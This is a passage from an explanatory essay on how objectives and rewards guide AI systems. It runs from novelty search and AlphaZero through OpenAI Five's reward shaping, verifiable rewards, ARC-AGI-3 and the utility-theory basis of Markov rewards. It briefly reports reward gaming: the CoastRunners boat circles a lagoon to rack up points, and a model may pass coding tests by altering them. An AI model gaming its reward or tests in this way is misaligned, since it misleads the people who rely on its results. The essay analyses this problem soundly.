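The goal has no influence on the search until the last step. Once 50 robots have finished in the dead end, the next one there might be only 0.2 metres from its nearest neighbours, while the robot on the open route might be nine metres from any of them. Novelty search therefore selects the robot on the open route. Its descendants can explore further, and one of them may eventually reach the goal.

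Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than search by objective, both in the maze and at getting two-legged robots to walk. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested both methods in a series of harder mazes. On a score for closeness to the goal, the best robots from novelty search averaged 295.8 in a medium maze and 292.2 in a very hard one, so the extra difficulty lowered their scores only slightly. In the most deceptive maze, search by objective failed in all 100 runs. A random search failed too, which suggests that novelty search does more than explore at random.

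*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes more broadly that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps guide a search. This fits the kitchen robot's delayed reward, which gave the robot no guidance along the way. It fits next-word prediction less well, because a language model gets a usable signal from every word, however far the model is from understanding the text.

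Novelty is itself a score, so the robots' success in the maze experiments doesn't mean that a search can do without an objective function. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes novelty search as identical to a standard evolutionary algorithm except that novelty replaces the usual measure of success. The score is unusual because it depends on where earlier robots finished. The first robot to reach a corner scores highly, and the fiftieth scores badly. The experiments show that the most useful objective function to follow during a search may differ from the one that describes success.

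Someone also has to decide what counts as new. Comparing where the robots end up works well in a maze because the task is to get somewhere. If the program compared how often they turned left, they might discover endless new patterns of turning without leaving the first corridor. The maze's walls also help by limiting how many new places there are to find. In an open field, a robot could keep finding new places forever while going in the wrong direction. And the robots that solve the maze have learned one skill, which is far from general intelligence.

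### Adaptability as the target

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that generality is the wrong goal. They would rather build systems that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They propose measuring how quickly the systems learn something new.

They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. They also argue that limited resources favour specialists. A system with 1,000 hours of training can spend 100 hours on each of ten tasks, but only one hour on each of a thousand. In their view, even people are specialists. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

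Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

Byrnes had already answered a similar argument in *Response to Blake Richards*. He uses "general" as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", which allows for exceptions. If a system that is general in this sense didn't know how to work out the shapes of proteins, it could download AlphaFold, a specialised program that does. If no such program existed, it could read the research and try to invent one.

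Byrnes's reply is convincing about the theorem. The theorem covers every possible problem, including countless ones nobody will ever need to solve, so it doesn't rule out a system that is good at everything people care about. The argument from limited resources is stronger, but it holds only if practice at one task does little to improve performance on the others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but point out that some interfere with each other. Amodei's account of GPT-2 suggests that breadth can improve a model's abilities as well as dilute them.

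Speed of learning could serve as an objective function, but only after someone decides which tasks count and how much. For example, system A might learn chess in one hour and nursing in 1,000, while system B takes ten hours and 500. If the tasks count equally, B is faster, taking 510 hours in total against A's 1,001. If chess counts a hundred times as much as nursing, A is faster, with 1,100 weighted hours against B's 1,500. Goldfeder and colleagues say that tasks outside the human range must have utility, but they leave the definition of utility to others.

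### Whether general abilities follow quickly

Next-word prediction is the best available test of whether general abilities follow quickly once somebody has found a good objective, and it suggests that they don't. In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated how predictable English is by asking people to guess the next character. A language model's loss is the same kind of measure, but GPT-3 came 69 years later.

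The main change in the meantime was scale. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that older types of neural network would probably have worked too, given enough computing power and text. It quotes Sutskever's opinion that the ideas were already there, and that the field lacked data, computing power and the conviction to use them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from doing more or less the same pre-training at a million times the scale.

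Prediction might still have reached a limit. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical post from the time of GPT-3, forecast that bigger models would sound as if they were reasoning abstractly but would remain relatively weak at doing so. Later models have reasoned far better than the post forecast. But they were also trained with reinforcement learning after pre-training, so their success doesn't show how far prediction alone would have got.

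That extra stage provides the best evidence that changing the objective can speed up AI progress. From late 2024, developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the highest score on this index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before.

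These figures show that progress sped up, but they do not identify the cause. The change that Epoch dates to April 2024 came months before OpenAI released o1, an early model with extensive training of the new kind, so something else may have started it. Developers also increased computing power along with the new training. Sutskever told Patel, citing what people were saying on Twitter, that they now used more of it for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. He also suspects that they choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would raise an index made of benchmarks faster than general ability. To separate these effects, a developer would have to train copies of one model with the same data and computing power, changing only the objective.

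Reinforcement learning towards a checkable goal was also an old objective, which game-playing programs had used for years. Language models added a good starting point. Unlike the kitchen robot, which had to find its first reward by chance, a model that has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics can solve some problems from the outset and learn from its successes. It still learns slowly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that this kind of training provides between a thousand and a million times less information per hour than pre-training.

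## What games supply that most other settings do not

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), received one number per game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw in games that allow one. It earned nothing for capturing a piece or surrounding territory. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it started with random moves and no knowledge except the rules. After 21 million games of Go against itself, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. A separately trained copy won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and drew the rest.

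AlphaZero's reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss is enough for a player who only wants to win at Go, because such a player cares about nothing else, including the margin of victory. The reward also handles risk correctly. Suppose one move leads to a narrow win 80 per cent of the time, and another leads to a crushing win 70 per cent of the time. Their expected rewards are 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so AlphaZero should choose the first. The reward is therefore a utility function for this player. It would be wrong for a mother teaching her son to play, who might want to lose narrowly now and then so that he asks for another game.

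### Why the reward works in Go

A program can apply the rules of Go to determine who has won, so nobody had to judge 21 million games. But people usually finish a game by agreeing which stones are dead, which a program can't simply calculate. Programmers therefore use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give any final position a definite score. Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that most sets of Go rules agree in most cases, with rare exceptions.

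The variables in a game also form a closed set, so nothing outside it, such as the weather, can turn a won position into a lost one. AlphaZero's input for Go consists of 17 grids, which show where each player's stones were in the last eight positions and whose turn it is.

The rules of a game are stable, so whatever AlphaZero learned in its first million games was still true in its last million. In 34 hours, it played as many games as a person playing one-hour games day and night would play in about 2,400 years. This wasn't cheap, because generating the games took 5,000 specialised chips. But losing a game harmed nobody, and AlphaZero could start another at once.

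Finally, everyone agrees on what winning is. The two players want opposite results, but they would both give the finished game the same score.

Without definite rules or agreement about winning, DeepMind would have had no obvious number to give the program. If the variables had not formed a closed set, the number might have left something out. If the rules had kept changing, or playing each game had taken far more resources, the objective would still have been correct but much harder to learn from.

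### When the right objective is hard to learn from

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Like Go, it has an undisputed winner. But OpenAI Five, the program OpenAI built to play it, makes about 20,000 moves in a game of about 45 minutes, while a game of Go usually takes about 150 moves. If the program loses, it is hard to tell which moves caused the loss, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

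Discounting adds to the difficulty. According to OpenAI (2018), one training run raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997 per move. A win 20,000 moves away is worth about 0.25 per cent of its full value at the higher factor and practically nothing at the lower one.

The team wanted to maximise the chance of beating professional players, but in practice it trained the program on a weighted sum of many signals. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) list the weights in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, including these:

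| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying one of the enemy's barracks | 6 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |

The designers penalized killing an enemy because a kill also brings gold and experience, and they thought the total reward would otherwise be too high. Players also grow much stronger as a game goes on, so late events would have dominated the sum. To correct for this, the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by a factor that shrinks by 40 per cent every ten minutes, so that a reward of 1 counts as 0.216 after half an hour.

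The designers chose the signals at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, although OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 games that opponents abandoned. All these games used only 17 of the 117 heroes normally available.

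OpenAI also tried rewarding only the result. In a simpler one-on-one version of the game, training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while partway through. The program reached a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a scale based on match results, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best program. Berner and colleagues later ran a small test on the full five-player game. The program rewarded only for winning reached a rating of 155 and consistently beat a hand-written program rated at 100, but it needed far more games than one trained on the weighted sum. The program rewarded only for winning seemed weak early in a game and good at coordinating fights near the end.

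So a program could learn from the true objective, but only very inefficiently. The tests don't show whether a program rewarded only for winning would eventually have beaten OG, because both were much smaller than the ten-month training run that produced the program that beat OG.

The extra signals can also make something other than winning the best way to score. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes a similar reward for a simpler strategy game that gives 10 points for winning, 4 for each combat unit made and 1 for each resource harvested. A program that wins after making two combat units and harvesting nothing would score 18, while one that draws after making six and harvesting ten resources would score 34.

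DeepMind (2020) explains that extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*. In a potential-based scheme, each situation has a value, and the agent earns the change in value when it moves between situations. Without discounting, an agent that gained a point for every ten metres towards a finishing line would lose a point for every ten metres back, so driving in a circle would earn nothing. Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on this idea but say its guarantees do not apply to these rewards. For example, their program kept its reward for gaining gold even if it later lost the gold.

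### A wrong objective inside a game

Most people would say the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when researchers trained a program to maximise the score, which they had assumed would reflect how well it raced.

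The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets over and over, just as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and repeatedly caught fire. It still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

In its summary of this case, DeepMind calls the points a shaping reward, an extra reward added to help the program learn. By OpenAI's account, they were the game's ordinary score. The researchers had adopted that score rather than writing their own formula, and it worked well enough for people, who wanted to finish the race anyway. A game may therefore have both a clear idea of winning and a score that fails to measure it. The mistake was at least easy to notice, because anyone who watched the burning boat go in circles could tell that it wasn't winning.

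Mathewson describes how Sony AI's program for the racing game Gran Turismo was first rewarded for its progress round the track. When the car in front was fast enough, the program learned to follow it rather than risk a crash by overtaking. The researchers added a reward for overtaking. They also wanted the program to respect racing's rules of sportsmanship, which they called important but "under-specified". Drivers can agree on who finished first and still disagree about whether the winner drove fairly.

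### Taking the properties away

Most work lacks at least one of the properties that make Go convenient. For example, no rule determines whether a finished biography is good. Sales, reviews and prizes could each provide a score, but they might rank two biographies differently, and a reader might reasonably disagree with all of them.

The rules of Go fix in advance everything that counts toward the result. A dam's effects may be measurable, but its engineers can't be sure they have listed all the ones that matter. They may count electricity, irrigation and flood control, and find out years later that a fishery downstream depended on the silt that the dam now holds back.

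The experts who choose the strains for next winter's flu vaccine have a clear aim, but they must decide months ahead while the virus keeps mutating. Games can also change. OpenAI reported that Dota 2 received an update about every two weeks, and Berner and colleagues moved their program to a new version eight days before the match against OG. They did not have to start again because most of what the program had learned still applied.

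A country choosing where to bury its nuclear waste cannot repeat the decision many times to learn from the results. It will probably build one site, and a serious leak might not appear for thousands of years. Engineers can run a simulation as often as they like, but it contains only what they thought to include. Mathewson makes this point about reinforcement learning in general, arguing that researchers have been able to program rewards because they also programmed the environments, but "we do not program the world".

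Hospitals allocating donor kidneys have good records of who survived and for how long, but they don't agree on what to maximise. Giving each kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life tends to favour younger people, while giving it to whoever has waited longest treats everyone's time in the queue equally. With better data, doctors would know how many years of life each policy saves, but they would still have to decide whether that is the right thing to count.

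These differences are matters of degree, and a system can still work when one property is missing. Dota 2 hides much of the map from each team, and its rules change fairly often, but OpenAI Five could still play it because the other advantages remained.

### Mathematics and programming

Mathematics and programming fall between Go and the biography, because a computer can check some of the results. A *verifiable reward* is one that comes from an automatic check, such as a proof checker, software tests or a comparison with a known answer.

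Sutskever described the usual training method in his interview with Patel. A developer gives a model a problem, and the model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution. The model learns nothing until it has finished, when a check grades the solution and training applies that grade to every step. If the solution passes, all the steps become more likely, including any irrelevant or mistaken ones that did no harm.

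*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and the field provides an exact measure of correctness. It adds that collecting the knowledge and building the measures are expensive, so the fields where the investment pays off will be automated first. In Go, by comparison, DeepMind got its measure of correctness from the rules of the game.

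How much a check covers depends on its type. Suppose a programmer wants a function that finds the median of a list, the middle value when the numbers are in order. She writes two tests: the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and a list containing only 5 should give 5. A program that works only for lists of odd length passes both. More tests would catch this fault, but tests of the output wouldn't show whether a colleague could understand the code, whether it was secure, or whether the customer would have been better off with the average. A model may also pass the tests without writing a correct program, for instance by altering them.

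A proof checker is much stricter, since it confirms that every step follows from the ones before. But it verifies a proof only of the statement somebody typed in. Suppose a mathematician who wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes asks a computer to prove that for every number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*. If she leaves out "larger than *n*", the computer can give 2 as the prime every time, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. The checker also cannot determine whether a theorem is interesting, which is a large part of choosing what to prove.

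A check on the final answer is the weakest of the three, because a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Still, all three give a definite outcome and are easy to repeat, which explains why developers have concentrated on these subjects. People also widely agree about the part that the check covers. Mathematicians rarely dispute whether a formal proof is valid, though they often disagree about whether it was worth having.

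### Games that do not reveal the goal

In every case so far, somebody gave the program a score to maximise. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, tests whether AI systems can work out the goal for themselves. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys or select a cell. An AI system is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not how to win.

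*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one of the games, in which small patterned tiles indicate which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Players have to discover this by experimenting, although the game helps somewhat by showing their progress from one level to the next.

The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the system takes, squared. If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and the system needs 20, the system scores (10/20)² = 25 per cent. If the system needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished ones score nothing.

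The foundation included a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve all the games therefore means that some people can solve each one. At release, the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent.

By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The standard harness lets any model carry forward notes it selects. The other preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much these features helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not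 the model* criticises a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two models were tested with different harnesses.

Even Astra's lower score is a large advance, and it is evidence that an AI system does not always need to be told its objective. With the more helpful harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

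The players were looking for a goal that already existed. Each game's designer had written a fixed win condition into its code, and the game confirmed when a player had met it. A player who wonders what the patterned tiles are for has a right answer to find, but a town council deciding what to do with an empty piece of land does not, because part of its task is to decide what would count as a good use. ARC Prize says that the games have predictable mechanics and "closed-ended" goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

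The benchmark's score also reduces a broad idea to one number. The ARC-AGI-3 paper says that intelligence involves using data, time, computing power and risk efficiently, then makes what it calls an "opinionated decision" to measure all of these by counting actions. The score does not count thinking between actions. Astra's run with the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the set's 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. A score that included cost would have made Astra look much less efficient, though still able to solve the puzzles.

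### A success outside games

A single objective can work well in the physical world when people can measure most of what they want. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by DeepMind and Google with Trane Technologies, which makes building management systems. Their program controlled the cooling equipment at two real facilities. Its objective was to minimise energy use, subject to constraints that kept the equipment within its operating limits and the buildings cool enough. It cut energy use by about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other.

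The constraints were essential because, without them, the program could have saved energy by switching the cooling off. With them in place, the objective covered nearly everything the owners needed from the system. An energy meter gave an undisputed measure of the outcome, and the laws of physics do not change, unlike the rules of Dota 2. The program could not run millions of trials on an occupied building, so the researchers trained it partly on records of how the equipment had run before.

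This result counts against the claim that objective functions work only in games. It comes from two sites and one kind of equipment, but the same approach should suit other machines with a measurable output and known limits. Applying the approach to the design of the building would be harder, because the owners would also have to decide how much they cared about daylight, noise and the view.

### High scores and usefulness

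In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel he found it confusing that models did so well on difficult tests when their economic impact was so far behind. He gave the example of asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, it apologises again and brings back the first.

One of Sutskever's explanations is that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded. Another is that models learn too narrowly from what they practise, which he illustrated by comparing two students. The first practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they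 can find and then generate more.

The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives some evidence of this kind of practice. It argues that models had trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in two earlier ARC tests, whether or not the developers intended it. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the tests nor the numbering. This suggests the model had seen such puzzles before, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

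Competitive programming is almost as convenient as Go. Each problem comes with tests, the rules are stable, and a contestant can try thousands of problems without harming anyone. A working programmer, however, often has to find out what a customer needs, add to code that other people will maintain, and decide when a feature isn't worth building. Sutskever was offering an analogy and had no measurements to support it. Poor transfer from tests to work is also only one possible cause of the gap, since companies may need years to reorganise around a new tool, even a good one.

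Patel suggested two remedies. Developers could add training environments that reward good judgement as well as correct answers, or look for a way of learning that carries over between tasks. The first would require somebody to turn good judgement about software into a score. The second might need fewer scores, but developers would have to overcome poor generalisation, which Sutskever considers the more fundamental problem.

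## When a set of preferences can be written as one number

AlphaZero's reward ranks every prospect correctly for someone who only wants to win at Go. A taxi passenger cares about her flight, her comfort and her time. Whether a single number can rank her prospects correctly depends on how she compares them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the exact conditions in the 1940s.

### The four axioms

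Their theorem is about *lotteries*, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. The short cut that might make the passenger miss her flight is a lottery, and so is the ring road that always takes 30 minutes, since a certain outcome has probability 1. A ≽ B means the passenger likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and A ~ B means she is indifferent between them. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives her A with probability p and B otherwise.

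*Completeness*: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.

The completeness axiom requires the passenger to be able to compare a quick trip that makes her carsick with a slow one that doesn't. She must prefer one or be indifferent between them. Some philosophers reject this axiom because they think certain values, such as justice and mercy, cannot be ranked against each other.

*Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

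Suppose a driver prefers the motorway to the road through town, and the road through town to the coast road. Her preferences can be written as one number per route only if she also prefers the motorway to the coast road. If she preferred the coast road to the motorway, the motorway would need a higher number than the town road, the town road a higher number than the coast road, and the coast road a higher number than the motorway, which is impossible.

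*Independence* means that for any A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

A traveller prefers an electric taxi to a diesel one, but one booking in ten fails and she has to take the bus. Because that risk is the same whichever taxi she books, she should still book the electric one.

Independence is more controversial than this example suggests. An operator has one free taxi and two equally urgent customers, Anna and Ben. The operator might not mind which of them gets it, but might still think it better to toss a coin than to choose. The axiom rules this out, because it implies that if sending the taxi to Anna is as good as sending it to Ben, a coin toss between the two can't be better than either.

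Bowling and colleagues point to a weaker principle that follows from independence and is harder to reject. A passenger decides at home that if the bridge is closed, she will take the tunnel rather than the ferry. If she then finds the bridge closed, and has learned nothing else, she should still prefer the tunnel. Some goals violate even this principle, including those that limit an average, such as the expected number of collisions.

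*Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Let A be catching the flight in comfort, B catching it carsick, and C missing it. At some odds, the passenger would be indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a gamble that gives either A or C.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes a preference that has no such odds, because it puts safety first and treats any chance of a disaster, however small, as worse than any safe outcome. Let A now be a quick safe trip, B a slow safe trip, and C a crash. The gamble is better than the slow trip when p is exactly 1 and worse at any lower p, so the two are never equal. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy only the other three axioms can still be represented, but may need a list of numbers, in which each number matters only when the earlier ones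 tie. A taxi that followed such a list would consider travel time only when two routes were equally safe, which almost never happens on real roads.

### How to build a utility function

The theorem is that a set of preferences satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u with two properties:

A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B)

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

The first property means that u ranks lotteries in the same order as the passenger does. The second means that a lottery's utility is the expected value of its outcomes' utilities.

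Continuity also gives a way to find the numbers. The passenger's best outcome, catching her flight in comfort, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, missing it, gets 0. She then chooses between being carsick for certain and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. At p = 0.99 she takes the gamble, and at p = 0.8 she would rather be carsick. If she is indifferent at p = 0.9, the carsick trip has a utility of 0.9. The same method might give a utility of 0.84 for catching the flight after a run to the gate.

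These numbers can now settle a choice she has not been asked about. The winding road always makes her carsick, so it is worth 0.90. The road through town gets her there in comfort 70 per cent of the time, leaves her running for the gate 25 per cent of the time, and makes her miss the flight 5 per cent of the time. It is worth

0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.91

so she should go through town.

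Averaging the utilities follows from the assumptions already made. Independence lets her replace each outcome with the gamble she considers equally good. The road through town then becomes a 91 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 9 per cent chance of the worst, and the winding road becomes a 90 per cent chance of the best and a 10 per cent chance of the worst. Since both are now gambles between the same two outcomes, she prefers the road through town, which has the better odds.

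The scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 50 and adding 20 would turn 0.90 into 65 and 0.91 into 65.5 without changing her choices. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a number such as 7 has no meaning by itself. They compare rewards to the words of a sentence, and the preferences those rewards represent to the sentence's meaning. On this view, two different reward functions can mean the same thing, as two differently worded sentences can.

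The numbers accounted for both the passenger's flight and her stomach, but she had to provide the break-even points. The function only organises the preferences she already had.

### From one choice to a sequence

So far, each outcome has been a whole trip. To turn a trip's utility into rewards, a designer has to divide that utility among the trip's steps.

Bowling and colleagues define a *step* t as one observation and one action, and a *history* h as a sequence of steps. The history t·h begins with t and continues with h. They define a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the histories it has produced so far are always at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho call this a natural definition but only one of several. This definition would not rank two policies that kept overtaking each other forever.

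The four axioms already guarantee a utility for every history. To guarantee a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. For each step t there must be a discount γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for any A and B:

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

In terms of utilities, this means

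u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Adding the same step before two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse which one is preferred, and how much the difference shrinks depends only on that step.

The axiom is easiest to picture when γ(t) = 1, which makes each side a coin toss. Let t be a minute at a red light, A the motorway and B the road through town. On the left side, heads gives the passenger the red light and then the motorway, and tails gives her the town road with no red light. The right side swaps the routes, so heads gives her the red light and then the town road, and tails gives her the motorway with no red light. Both tosses give her an even chance of each route and an even chance of the delay, and the axiom requires her not to mind which route the delay comes before.

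Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a reward r and a discount γ exist such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where the empty history, in which nothing happens, has a utility of 0. A history is worth the reward for its first step plus the discounted worth of everything that follows. One direction of the proof is short. If A is the history h and B is the empty history, the equation above becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h), so r(t) is simply the utility of the step on its own.

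A taxi can take a passenger by motorway or through town, and each trip has two steps. Queueing to join the motorway has a reward of −3 and a discount of 0.9, and dropping the passenger off on time has a reward of 10. Working backwards, we value the drop-off at 10 because nothing follows it, so the whole trip is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. Going through town has a reward of −1 and the same discount, but leads to a late drop-off worth 7. That trip is worth −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3, so the taxi should take the motorway.

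A longer trip is worth r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …, where each step has its own discount. This is more flexible than a single fixed γ. For example, a crash could have a reward of −100 and a discount of 0, so nothing after it would count. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis with showing that a fixed discount can't capture every preference people might consider rational.

### Two tasks that no Markov reward can express

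A designer might define a task for a learning agent as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths the agent could follow. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already shown that, for each kind of definition, there is at least one task that no Markov reward can express.

One of their two main examples can be illustrated with Bob as a taxi that drives to the airport and back, taking either the motorway or the town road each way. Alice wants photographs of both roads, so Bob should go by one and return by the other. If he goes out by motorway, returning through town must score more than returning by motorway, and if he goes out through town, the reverse must be true. But a Markov reward for the drive home depends only on that drive, so whatever the rewards and discounts, one road must score at least as much as the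 other in both cases.

Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom, under which an earlier step can only shrink a preference, not reverse it. Alice violates this axiom because her preference between two ways home reverses when Bob takes a different road out. Certain attitudes to risk also violate it, because they make the best choice depend on how lucky the agent has been so far.

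In the other example, Alice accepts only the policy of taking the motorway and, if ever in town, giving way to buses. Bob considers taking the motorway and, if ever in town, cutting in front of buses. Since neither policy leads into town, both produce the same trips and earn the same reward.

Alice's preference satisfies all five axioms but violates the assumption that policies matter only because of the histories they produce. Whether this violation can be removed depends on why she cares about the buses. If she is thinking of roadworks that might close the motorway, including them among the possible events will make the two policies lead to different histories. If she wants a taxi that would behave well in a town it is certain never to enter, she cares about something that no history contains. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines a related class of "modal" tasks, which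 concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

### How common such tasks are

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for deciding whether a Markov reward exists for a task. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, where the weight is the discounted number of times Bob can expect to take that action in that situation. Alice's task therefore becomes a list of inequalities with the rewards as unknowns. Linear programming, a standard technique, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

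They ran this method on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. Sets of very dissimilar policies were harder to express with a reward. This is good evidence that failures also occur outside a few contrived puzzles. But the sets were drawn at random, not chosen to represent tasks people want, so the experiment does not measure how often those tasks would have no suitable reward.

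The result also depends on how strictly Alice defines success. Suppose she accepts any round trip except one that goes through town both ways. A point for each use of the motorway gives the acceptable trips scores of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0, which separates them. If she insists that all three acceptable trips score the same, switching roads can't change the score on either leg, so the unacceptable trip must score the same too.

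### Adding memory

A small change to the taxi's state fixes the photography task. If the state includes the road the taxi took on the way out, "coming home through town after taking the motorway" and "coming home through town after coming through town" are different steps, and Alice can give them different rewards. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simple way of constructing states resolves this kind of counterexample.

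*Reward Machines* (2020) develops a general form of such memory. A reward machine has a finite number of states. Each event can move it from one state to another, and its state determines which rewards apply. It can express every Markov reward and some rewards that depend on history, but not those that require counting without limit. For example, an operator who wanted equal numbers of trips to the north and south of the city, however long the service life, would need a machine with infinitely many states.

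The memory can also be a number. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running total, called a stock, to the agent's state. Abel and Ho note that this allows goals such as keeping a total within a range, for instance using between 30 and 40 kilowatt-hours in a day.

Memory can make learning harder, because an agent may need to learn what to do in each situation separately for every combination of facts it could remember. Ten yes-or-no facts about the past multiply the number of situations by 1,024. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for focusing on Markov rewards.

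### Whether the result is empty

If a reward may depend on the entire history, the fifth axiom is unnecessary. Bowling and colleagues point out that a designer could define the reward for a step t after a history h as the change in utility it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h with t added at the end. Over a whole trip, these rewards add up to the utility of the trip, because every intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. For the photographs, let a round trip by both roads have a utility of 1 and everything else, including an unfinished trip, a utility of 0. Driving out earns a reward of 0. Coming home through town then earns 1 − 0 = 1 after driving out on the motorway and 0 − 0 = 0 after driving out on the town road.

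Any preferences that meet the first four axioms have a reward of this kind, but a critic could fairly object that its existence explains very little, as with the reward that a stone maximises by lying still. To write the reward down, Alice would need to know the utility of every possible history, and a trip of 20 steps with ten possibilities at each step has 10²⁰ of them. Once she knew all those utilities, she would learn nothing new from the reward. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that the function may also be impossible to compute for any agent or observer with limited memory.

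The reward hypothesis would still exclude preferences that violate one of the four axioms. But a defender of the hypothesis can often remove a violation by describing the outcomes in more detail. The operator who preferred to toss a coin could treat "Anna gets the taxi after a fair draw" and "Anna gets the taxi because I picked her" as different outcomes, and would then no longer violate independence. If any such redescription is allowed, the axioms exclude almost no preferences.

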